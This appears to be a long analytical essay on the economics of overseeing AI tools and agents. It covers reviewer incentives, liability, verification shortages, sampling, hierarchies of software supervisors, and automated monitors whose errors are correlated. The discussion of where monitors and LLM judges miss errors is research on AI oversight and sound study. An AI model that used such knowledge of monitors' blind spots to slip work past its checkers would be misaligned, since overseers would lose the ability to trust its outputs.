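Losses are hard to estimate when a few errors are far worse than the rest. Suppose a firm produces 10,000 outputs a year with a 1% error rate, and one error in 10,000 costs $5 million while the others cost $500. The average loss per error is then about $1,000, which lowers the break-even error rate to about 0.6%, so checking pays. But the firm makes only 100 errors a year and would see a $5 million error about once a century. Its records would almost certainly show an average loss of $500, which would make checking look unprofitable.

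An average error rate can also hide a group of outputs that is worth checking. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) used a fact-checking experiment to work out when people should step in. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave the uncertain ones to people. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs contain 82 of the 100 errors, and the firm can tell which 1,000 they are. Checking only those costs $5,000 and cuts the total cost from $50,000 to about $22,000, even though checking everything would cost more than it saves.

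### When someone else bears the loss

Now suppose the tool is wrong 5% of the time, and the firm pays only $100 of each $500 loss while its customers bear the rest. A check saves the firm $4 on average and costs $5, so the firm skips it. Over 10,000 outputs the errors cost $250,000, of which the firm pays $50,000. Checking everything would have cut the combined cost to the firm and its customers to $100,000, but raised the firm's own cost to $60,000.

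The same conflict arises inside a firm, because the employee who does the checking rarely bears the loss from an error. In an example by Huang and colleagues, a worker gains 8 units from a successful task and loses 6 from a failed one, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12. If the worker could do the task by hand at a cost of 2.5 units, finding an error is worth 8 units to the worker and about 19 to the institution. The institution also counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a cost, so it wants much more checking than the worker will choose to do.

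Huang and colleagues find that, in this model, a small improvement in the tool can switch a worker from doing a task by hand to delegating it entirely, with no partial delegation in between. Some workers then become less valuable to the institution, even though nobody has misjudged the tool or made a mistake in reasoning.

Making the firm pay for all the damage removes the conflict between the firm and its customers. In the example with the 5% error rate, a check would save the firm $20 instead of $4, so it would start checking. But at an error rate of 1%, a check saves $4 even if the firm pays the full $500, so liability would change who pays but not the number of errors. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh compare liability for the companies that develop AI with liability for those that use it, and conclude that holding the users liable can be desirable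 only if it leads them to monitor.

Liability also does little if the person held responsible has no good way to find errors. Passi and Singh warn that users of agents may become "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures they lacked the authority or resources to prevent. If a reviewer can find only 10% of errors, a $5 check doesn't pay until the error rate reaches 10%, even when the reviewer bears the full $500 cost of an error. Giving the reviewer better information about what the agent did would help more than a heavier penalty.

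### Why attention costs more as tools improve

The chance that a check finds an error, treated so far as fixed, depends in practice on how attentive the reviewer is, which an employer usually can't see. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, call the resulting difficulty the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of their research, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI gets more reliable, because they have to review outputs that are almost always correct. This differs from complacency because the reviewer may judge the tool accurately and still decide that looking closely isn't worth the effort.

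Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out a more general model that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. It works as follows:

1. The tool is wrong with probability p. A reviewer chooses how much effort to make, and more effort gives a better chance of correcting a wrong output.
2. The employer can't see the effort, so it pays a reward R for each output that turns out to be right.
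3. When the tool is right, the reviewer earns R without doing anything. Effort raises the reviewer's pay only when the tool is wrong, so its expected benefit is proportional to p·R.
4. The reviewer adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns. If p halves, R has to double to keep the effort the same.

Suppose a reviewer who puts in effort e, from 0 to 1, corrects an error with probability e, and that this effort costs the reviewer 5e² dollars. If the tool is wrong with probability p and the employer pays R dollars per correct output, the reviewer chooses e = p·R/10. To get an effort of 0.8, the employer has to pay $80 per correct output if the tool is wrong 10% of the time, $800 at 1%, and $8,000 at 0.1%, though the effort costs the reviewer only $3.20 each time. Nearly all the pay is for outputs that the tool got right by itself.

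Yin and colleagues prove that if a reviewer's pay depends only on whether outputs are right, the minimum payment needed to keep them checking grows without limit as errors disappear. This holds for bonuses for overall accuracy, random spot checks, and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. More elaborate rules might still cost less than the simple reward, because the minimum payment rises more slowly. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, the minimum triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while the simple reward rises a hundredfold.

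An employer may therefore prefer a worse tool. Suppose an error that gets through costs $50,000. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, a reward of $100 is enough to get full effort from the reviewer, who then corrects every error, so each output costs the employer $100. If the tool is wrong only 1% of the time, full effort requires a reward of $1,000. It is then cheaper to dismiss the reviewer and accept an average loss of $500 per output, but that is five times the cost of using the worse tool. With these numbers, the worse tool is cheaper only if an error costs more than $10,000. If an error cost $500, the employer would use the better tool and check nothing.

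Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) reached a similar result earlier in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, when an employer wants a person to put effort into learning which choice is best, the employer is more likely to let that person decide and to invest less in the AI's reliability. Employers can also delay adopting the tool, or rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

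The paradox depends heavily on the assumption that employers can reward reviewers but can't fine them. In the example, a fine of $800 for each error that gets through would produce the same effort as a reward of $800 for each correct output. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer would pay an average of only $1.60 per output. Few people would sign such a contract, but the threat of losing a job or a professional licence works in a similar way. The paradox should therefore be weaker for an accountant who signs off a company's books than for a temporary worker who labels pictures.

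Yin and colleagues propose a cheaper solution, a bonus for reviewers who correct planted errors. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error, a $160 bonus produces an effort of 0.8 in the example and costs the employer an average of $6.40 per output. This cost doesn't depend on how often the tool itself is wrong, so the employer has no reason to prefer a worse tool. The bonus works only if reviewers can't recognize a planted error without doing the check, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing genuine mistakes that reviewers have corrected before. Their tests on survey and protein data assume that reviewers respond to pay as the model predicts, so the tests don't show how real people would behave.

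Experiments with people support parts of this account. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that changing how people earn rewards can reduce over-reliance on AI, but noted that the effect may fade as people get used to a bonus. People may also misjudge how often a tool fails, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that these errors affect whether a better tool improves the combined results of people and AI. In the $5 example, a reviewer who believes the error rate is 1% will skip the check, even if the tool has moved to harder work and is now wrong 3% of the time.

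### Catalini, Hui and Wu's four zones

Catalini and colleagues extend the check-or-skip decision to the whole economy. Their model gives each task two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × accumulated knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out / expert's experience

Doubling computing power halves the cost to automate every task but leaves the cost to verify unchanged. Experience lowers the cost to verify, because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it. But experts also charge more. Verification by a checker with twice the experience and three times the pay of another costs 50% more.

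A firm automates a task when automation costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than the firm's checking budget for the task. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone, such as a short piece of code | Runaway Risk Zone, such as a huge code base that nobody can afford to read |
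| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone, such as repairing an old roof | Pure Tacit Zone, such as choosing which new company to back |

Catalini and colleagues measure the danger by the "measurability gap", the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. The gap can understate the danger. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 35 are in the safe zone, 25 in the risk zone, 15 in the artisan zone and 25 in the tacit zone. Agents can do 60 tasks and people can verify 50, so the gap is 10, although 25 tasks are in the risk zone. The gap equals the risk zone minus the artisan zone, so it could be zero even if agents did a lot of work that people could not afford to verify.

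Firms have a reason to use agents in the risk zone whenever their share of the expected loss is smaller than the cost of checking, as in the example where customers paid $400 of each $500. Catalini and colleagues call this damage a "Trojan Horse" externality, a cost to others hidden in work that looks fine. Their examples include software that passes every test but has a security hole, and an automated hedge fund that earns steady returns while building up the risk of a crash. In the model, faulty work uses up resources that could have gone to consumption or investment, so recorded output can grow while people get poorer.

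They propose making firms liable for such damage. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) predicts that some companies will sell "liability-as-a-service", taking responsibility for agents' results. A company that has to pay for failures has a reason to find out which outputs need checking.

### Fewer people able to check

The cost to verify can also rise over time if agents take over the routine work that trains future checkers. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In their model, a person's experience grows through study and practice together and fades without them. If practice accounts for 70% of learning and automation removes 90% of it, experience eventually falls to about a fifth of its former level. Verification then costs five times as much, unless wages change or people find another way to practise.

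As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put these workers' employment 19% below that of their peers. The 16% fall was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces people's work, and employment was stable or growing where AI mostly assists them. These figures support the claim that beginners are losing routine work, but they can't show that experts will be scarce in ten years, because simulations might replace some of the lost practice. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to make simulation training far better.

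*The Institutional Window* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for people who already have the skill. It calculates the share of cases that people must work on themselves to stay able to take over from an AI. In the basic model, they learn only from cases where the AI fails, so they learn less as the AI improves. If working on one of these cases adds ten times as much skill as a person loses by leaving a case to the AI, people must work on half of all cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and on 91% when it fails 1% of the time.

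*The Institutional Window* shows that people must work on a larger share of cases as the AI improves, as long as checking a correct output teaches them less than diagnosing a failure. The size of this effect depends on how much they learn from correct outputs. If checking one teaches them half as much as diagnosing a failure, the required share rises only from about 15% to 17% as the failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, which would be too small an increase to worry a firm.

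### How well does the model hold up?

Catalini and colleagues don't estimate their model from data. They take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, so they can show that a shortage of verification is possible, but not how large it would be or when it would arrive. Their main conclusion also depends on counting agents' work as output only if people could afford to verify it. Work in the risk zone therefore adds nothing, even if correct. By contrast, under the check-or-skip rule, a firm that leaves 10,000 outputs unchecked at a 1% error rate still gets about 9,900 good ones.

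Catalini and colleagues define human verification in a way that makes the shortage of it look more permanent than it may be. They count a check as ordinary execution once people turn it into an automatic test, so human verification includes only the checks nobody has automated yet. Under this definition it will always look scarce, even if it shrinks to a few minutes a week.

Reviewers in an experiment by Hossain and colleagues worked 14% faster when the same facts were better arranged, so MIT Sloan's summary of the paper, that the time a person needs to check work is "fixed by biology", is too strong. That improvement is small compared with the fall in the cost of computing. But the gap between what agents can do and what people can check can widen only until agents can do every task. After that, any further fall in the cost of verification would narrow it. The gap therefore lasts only if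 verification stops getting cheaper, so the missing junior loop matters more to the argument than the speed of automation.

People also test many outputs by using them. Customers notice within minutes that a booking page doesn't work, so nobody has to inspect it first. The model partly accounts for this, because its verification cost is low when results come quickly. When results are slow, the model includes the expert's wage for the whole wait, because the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known. This overstates the attention required, since an expert who waits a year to see whether an investment works can do other things in the meantime. When outputs are tested by use, customers bear the losses from any faults they discover.

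### Rival models

Other economists disagree about what will limit output once AI can do most work. Catalini and colleagues review these economists' models and describe four that make clearly different predictions.

Restrepo (2025) expects AI eventually to do every task that growth depends on, including any essential checking. In that case, computing power limits growth, and total wages are no lower than before, but their share of national income falls towards zero. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that production is limited by its weakest link, so growth can explode only if AI removes every such link. Catalini and colleagues treat verification as the last of these links, even if it makes up only 1% of the work. By Amdahl's law, though, a 1% human share still allows a hundredfold speed-up.

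Acemoglu (2025) expects AI to raise productivity by less than 0.53% in total over ten years, partly because many tasks have no objective measure of success from which AI could learn. Agrawal and colleagues (2025) assume that AI tools can't supply human judgement, and conclude that better tools make flexible judgement more valuable and full automation less likely. Catalini and colleagues reply that agents are learning judgement too, and that someone who can judge one agent's work still can't judge the work of a hundred at once.

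| Model | What limits output | What we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | Computing power | Essential checking becomes automated, and wages take a shrinking share of income |
| Jones and Tonetti | The weakest remaining task | Modest growth until AI can do that task |
| Acemoglu | Tasks that AI can't easily learn | Small gains in recorded productivity |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Human judgement | Rising value of people who make good decisions |
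| Catalini and colleagues | Human verification | Rapid growth in recorded output, followed by losses from hidden faults |

Recorded output could distinguish Acemoglu's prediction from Catalini and colleagues' within a few years. Distinguishing Catalini and colleagues' prediction from Restrepo's is harder, because both allow recorded output to grow quickly and hidden faults appear only later. Insurance claims would help, since an insurer that covers agents' mistakes records when the work was done and when the damage appeared. If Catalini and colleagues are right, claims per unit of unchecked work should keep rising for years after firms stop checking it.

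## Can oversight grow more slowly than the number of tools?

Oversight can grow more slowly than the number of tools if people stop looking at every output. They can handle only the problems that the tools can't solve, check a random sample, let software do the checking, or run fewer tools and have them interrupt less often. Most of the saving comes from leaving work unread, so these methods work only as well as they catch the serious mistakes in that work.

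### Handling only the exceptions

Alfred Sloan, who once ran General Motors, wrote in 1924 that routine details never reached him: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, built a model of firms that work this way. Workers learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the rest to specialists who know more. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version of the model in which the number of workers that one specialist can support is:

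n = 1/(h(1 − z))

z is the share of problems that a worker solves alone, and h is the specialist's time per question as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a problem. Suppose a worker spends a day on each problem and the specialist spends a tenth of a day on each question, so h = 0.1. If workers solve 80% of their problems alone, 50 workers bring the specialist ten questions a day, which is a full day's work. If they solve 90% alone, one specialist can support 100 workers. This is almost the same calculation as fan-out, with the time between questions as the neglect time.

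The formula assumes that the specialist is busy every minute. If specialists do worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time, as drone operators do, each should support 35 workers instead of 50.

As long as z stays the same, the specialist's time still grows in proportion to the number of workers. Handling only exceptions reduces the attention each tool needs, but total attention grows more slowly than the number of tools only if the tools keep getting better at solving problems alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent is working for longer without a person. Longer runs should mean fewer questions per hour, but they don't show that the agent got more of its work right.

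The saving also depends on how quickly questions can be answered. *The Turing Valley* (2024) considers the case where handling a question takes as long as doing the job, so that h = 1. The specialist then handles no more problems than before, only harder ones, and can support five workers instead of 50 if each worker solves 80% of their own problems. The value of h is low when an agent asks one clear question, but may be close to 1 when it hands back 2,000 lines of broken code.

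The specialist's knowledge seems to matter too. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, the agent did more work per instruction when its user knew more about the subject. Experts may also pick jobs that agents do well, so their knowledge may not be the whole explanation.

Ide and Talamàs replace the workers with AI agents. They assume that computing power is plentiful and human time is scarce, so there are more agents than people can help. Output still grows as agents are added, because those without a specialist work alone. If agents solve 80% of problems and a specialist can solve 95%, fifty agents solve 40 of every 50 problems alone and 47.5 with the specialist's help. The specialist adds 7.5 solved problems by helping them, compared with 0.95 by attempting one problem directly. Another 50 agents with no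 specialist would add 40.

This is a strong reply to the claim that attention limits automated work, but the model assumes that an unsolved problem wastes only the agent's time. If each failure did as much damage as four successes were worth, the ten failures would cancel the 40 successes, and agents without a specialist would add nothing.

The formula also requires workers to know when they have failed. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, drop that assumption, because generative AI gives wrong answers that look right to anyone without knowledge of the subject. Somebody then has to validate the answers the AI is sure of as well as the ones it isn't. If validation takes the specialist a time v per problem, the formula becomes:

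n = 1/(v + h(1 − z))

With h = 0.1 and v = 0.05, a specialist can support about 14 agents that solve 80% of their problems and 17 that solve 90%. Without validation, the same improvement would double the number from 50 to 100. Validation limits the number of agents to 20 however good they become. Handling exceptions therefore works best where failures are obvious, such as a program crash or a bounced payment.

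In the model by Xu and colleagues, the span of control, measured as human workers per expert, first shrinks as AI improves and widens only later. When AI takes over front-line work, a firm needs fewer workers at first but about as many experts, so the span can shrink even while each expert is responsible for more output. The firm then hires workers who know more and refer fewer problems upwards, so each expert can support more of them. Xu and colleagues advise firms not to cut senior staff early, since experts may be most needed while the AI is still mediocre.

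### Supervisors of supervisors

A person can oversee many more tools by supervising other supervisors. If each supervisor oversees ten others, one person oversees ten supervisors, who oversee 100, who oversee 1,000, who oversee 10,000 tools. If all the supervisors are people, the firm employs 1,111 of them, about one for every nine tools, and human oversight still grows in proportion to the number of tools. If only the top supervisor is a person, that person oversees ten software supervisors, and adding a level multiplies the number of tools by ten without taking any more of the person's time.

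Each level loses some of what the person at the top wanted. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that this loss limits how large a firm can grow. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out the model. Let a be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. With n levels, the fraction that reaches the bottom is:

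A = a^(n − 1)

If a is 95%, 81% remains after the four hand-offs between five levels. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which each person reproduced a drawing or a story from the previous person's version. After eighteen people had redrawn an owl, the drawing was recognizably a cat.

Firms can lose less control by using fewer levels of supervision, but each supervisor then has more people to watch. A firm with 100 workers needs two hand-offs if each supervisor has ten subordinates and three if each has five. If each hand-off preserves 95% of control (a = 95%), two hand-offs preserve about 90%. Teams of five preserve more only if closer supervision raises a above about 96.6%.

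Control loss doesn't cancel the gain from growth. In the five-level example, 10,000 tools do 8,100 tools' worth of intended work, and another level would give more than nine times as much. Williamson's firms stop growing because each new level raises their wage bill tenfold but useful output only 9.5-fold. Cheap software makes that limit much higher. The main concern is that the other 1,900 tools' worth of work could do damage, since an agent that misreads an instruction may delete the wrong files. Williamson treats the lost work only as wasted wages.

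A loss of 5% per hand-off may also be too pessimistic for instructions to agents. Bartlett's subjects saw only the previous person's version, while software can copy the original instruction word for word to every level. But each level has to shorten the reports it passes up, because nobody at the top can read 10,000 of them. If each summary has a 95% chance of including a given problem, about one problem in five never reaches the person at the top.

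Economists disagree about whether hierarchy limits the size of a firm. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that it doesn't if employees can't tell when a superior is monitoring them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that their argument needs strong extra assumptions and that other economists refuted it mathematically in 1981. The dispute concerns employees who choose how hard to work. Unannounced checks on software are useful mainly because a random sample gives a fair picture of all the work.

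### Checking a sample

Suppose 1% of a tool's outputs are defective. The chance that 299 outputs picked at random are all sound is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. A person who checks 299 random outputs and finds no defects can therefore be 95% confident that the defect rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean outputs.

The number of checks hardly depends on the size of the batch, since a batch of 10,000 needs only about five fewer than a batch of a million. At ten minutes each, 299 checks take 50 hours, while checking everything would take about 1,700 hours for the smaller batch and 167,000 for the larger one. Once people have checked the sample, the tool can produce a hundred times as much of the same kind of work without requiring more attention. This is the clearest exception to the premise that attention must rise with the amount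 of automated work.

However, good tools often fail the test. A tool with a true defect rate of 0.5% meets the 1% standard, but it has only a 22% chance of producing 299 clean outputs in a row. If the plan allows for one defect, the sample has to grow to 473. If reviewers find only 80% of the defects in front of them, they need 373 clean outputs instead of 299 for the same assurance. Checking more outputs doesn't help with defects that reviewers can't see, such as the acceptable answer that an agent in a biology laboratory reached by the wrong method.

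Each different tool also needs its own sample. Twenty copies of one translation agent can share a sample if they do the same kind of work, but twenty different tools need 5,980 checks, or almost 1,000 hours. A new model or new instructions can change the defect rate, which makes the old sample out of date. A firm that updates three agents every month would need 36 samples a year, or about 1,800 hours of checking, close to a full-time job. With sampling, the amount of oversight depends on how many different tools a firm has and how often they change.

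A clean sample also does little to rule out a rare, expensive error. A million outputs with a defect rate just under 1% contain almost 10,000 defects. In the earlier example, where one error in 10,000 outputs costs $5 million, a sample of 299 has about a 3% chance of including that error. Work with that kind of risk needs a check on every output or a limit on what the tool can do.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies review how effective their past oversight was, and ranks this as the most laborious of the oversight measures it proposes. Few firms seem likely to do this carefully unless pressed to.

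### Letting software do the checking

An automatic checker can read every output and leave people only the ones it flags. In September 2026 Soni reported for Reuters that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. That comes to over 21,000 blocks, or less than one per running agent. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 3,500 hours, a month's work for some 22 people. These figures show how much screening can reduce what people have to read, but not how many harmful actions got through or how many harmless ones the software blocked.

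Anthropic has also tested an automatic code reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them if it had read every change. The engineers and whatever checks they used had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer would add to what they already catch. But the company doesn't report how many bugs there were or how many false alarms the reviewer raised, and the test leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

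The test also implies that the reviewer missed about two-thirds of the bugs people had missed. How worrying that is depends on the share of all bugs it misses, which Anthropic doesn't report. If it misses only 10% of all bugs, the ones it misses are largely the same ones people miss. If it misses two-thirds of all bugs, it is a weak checker whose misses have little to do with theirs. A firm that wants to drop human review needs the overall figure, because the reviewer would then also have to catch the bugs that people catch now.

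A firm might add a second checker to catch what the first one misses. If each misses a share p of errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is:

p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so the second checker catches only 45% of the errors the first one missed, instead of 90%.

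Measured correlations between AI models are often about that high. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. With only 400 pairs, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.68. Adjusting for how hard each question was for weaker models hardly changed the result for leading models, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the correlation.

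Adding more checkers of the same kind quickly stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. The nine models together were right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven, so a rule that lets work through whenever every checker approves it would be much less safe than it sounds.

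Some of those errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed. Forecasts have a clearer right answer, and their errors were even more correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research put the figure for human forecasters at 0.1–0.3. Both papers used models that are now old, but newer ones aren't necessarily safer, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable.

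Buying checkers from different companies may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found almost no such difference among leading models, with an average correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within one.

They did find that the errors of strong and weak models were only weakly correlated, at 0.07. Suppose a firm lets an answer through when two checkers agree and sends it to a person when they disagree. The table uses typical accuracies from the same experiment.

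| Two checkers | Both wrong, so an error gets through | They disagree, so a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong models, each wrong 8% of the time | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| One strong model and one weak one, wrong 34% of the time | 3.6% | 35% |

The weak model lets fewer errors through because it makes different mistakes, but people then have to judge five times as many answers. Variety also improves a majority vote less than the correlations suggest. A vote among six leading models and five weaker ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes and was right 91.5% of the time. A vote among the three leading models from different companies was equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes but was right 93.3% of the time.

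A check that relies on a different kind of evidence may avoid this trade-off. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) looks for such checks and describes a system that calls a logic solver only when five models split three to two. Running a program or comparing an invoice with a bank statement also provides evidence that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. Osmani has his agents write a passing test or produce a screenshot, and estimates, without measuring it, that this covers the routine 80% of the work. But an agent that misunderstood the task may write a test that repeats the mistake, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the defects in code that passed its visible tests.

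Automation can also increase the amount of oversight needed. Chan and colleagues distinguish the demand for oversight from the capacity to provide it. Agents add capacity because they leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, in ways that employees wouldn't accept. But agents also produce more work to check. Whether automated checkers close the gap between demand and capacity therefore depends on how much extra output the firm uses them to justify. A person still has to decide whether to trust the checkers.

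### Fewer and quieter tools

Osmani recommends running only as many agents as a person can properly review, which he puts in the low single digits for most people. He bases this on experience and gives no measurements. The idea comes from software queues, where the producer slows down to match the consumer. A cap limits the number of tools, so it doesn't make oversight grow more slowly as tools are added. It can still help. In the earlier queue example where each extra agent lengthened every interaction, going from five agents to ten cut the number running from 2.6 to 2.1.

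He also suggests reviewing several agents' work in one sitting. If regaining context takes two minutes and each review takes five, four separate visits take 28 minutes. One sitting takes 22 minutes if the four agents work on the same project, since the reviewer regains context only once. If they work on unrelated projects, the reviewer still regains context four times, and the only saving is fewer interruptions to other work.

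Merging tools reduces the time spent on upkeep and reconciling. In the earlier example, 20 tools take 41.5 hours a week to oversee. If ten tools did the same work, with the same upkeep for each tool, upkeep would fall from 10 hours to 5 and reconciling from 9.5 to 2.25, for a total of 29.25 hours. Checking would still take 20 hours, because the amount of output is the same. Merging everything into a single tool would cut the total only to 22.5 hours. Merging therefore saves little more once checking is most of the work. A merged tool may also need longer instructions, which would reduce the saving.

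Tools can also need attention less often. A practitioner writing for MPT Solutions publishes blog posts through an automatic pipeline that fetches each post again and checks it for a missing image or a repeated title. It sends an alert only if it finds one of these faults, so the writer no longer reads every post. The writer knew to check for both faults because they had happened before. If there is no alert, the post has neither fault, but a new kind of fault would go unnoticed until a reader complained.

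The same writer records each decision in a file that the agents read, so that nobody has to make it twice. This is one way to shrink the share of decisions that are new, a possibility that Liang's model rules out. If 80 of the next 100 questions repeat old ones, the person answers only 20, and that share should fall further as the file grows. However, one wrong or outdated answer in the file can affect every later task. The evidence is one person's experience, with no figures for the time saved.

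Ranking requests doesn't reduce their number, as the earlier payment system example showed, so it saves a person time only if they also stop answering below some rank. Someone who answers the 30 most important requests a day spends the same time whether 50 or 500 arrive. But with 500, 470 requests go unanswered instead of 20, and the agents that sent them must wait, give up or guess.

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, use the word "toil" for manual, repetitive work that grows with a service. They aim to keep it below half of each engineer's time so that they can spend the rest automating it. If a person spends 40% of the week answering agents' questions, doubling the number of agents would raise that to 80%. Under Google's rule, they could add only a quarter more agents before having to reduce how much each one asks, so they would have to fix the problem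 while they still had time. The rule works less well for reviews that need fresh judgement each time, since these may be impossible to automate.

### Combining the methods

Suppose 20 tools produce a million outputs a year in total, and a person takes ten minutes to check each one. Checking everything would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 people working full time. Instead, a firm could have software read everything and flag one output in a thousand for a person to check, and have people also check 299 random unflagged outputs from each tool. The flagged outputs would take 167 hours and the samples 997, for a total of about 1,160 hours, a little over half of one person's working year.

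In this example, if the number of outputs doubles, reviewing flagged outputs takes twice as long but checking the samples takes the same time, so oversight rises by only 14%. If the firm instead doubles the number of different tools and keeps total output the same, oversight rises by 86%. Even if every sample is clean, up to 1% of the outputs that pass could still be wrong, which may be acceptable for product descriptions but not for drug doses.

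| Method | What people's time depends on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Handling exceptions | The number of problems that tools can't solve | Tools don't recognize their own mistakes |
| Software supervisors in layers | The number of supervisors directly below the person | Each hand-off loses instructions or hides problems |
| Sampling | The number of different tools and how often they change | The sample misses a rare, serious error |
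| Automated checking | The number of flagged outputs, plus time spent auditing the checkers | Checkers share the same blind spots |
| A cap on agents | The cap itself | The firm gives up useful work |
| Consolidation | The amount of output, with less upkeep and reconciling | Checking still takes as long |
| Recording decisions | The number of new kinds of decision | A wrong answer affects every later task |
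| Answering only the top-ranked requests | The number of requests the person chooses to answer | Agents below the cut-off wait or guess |
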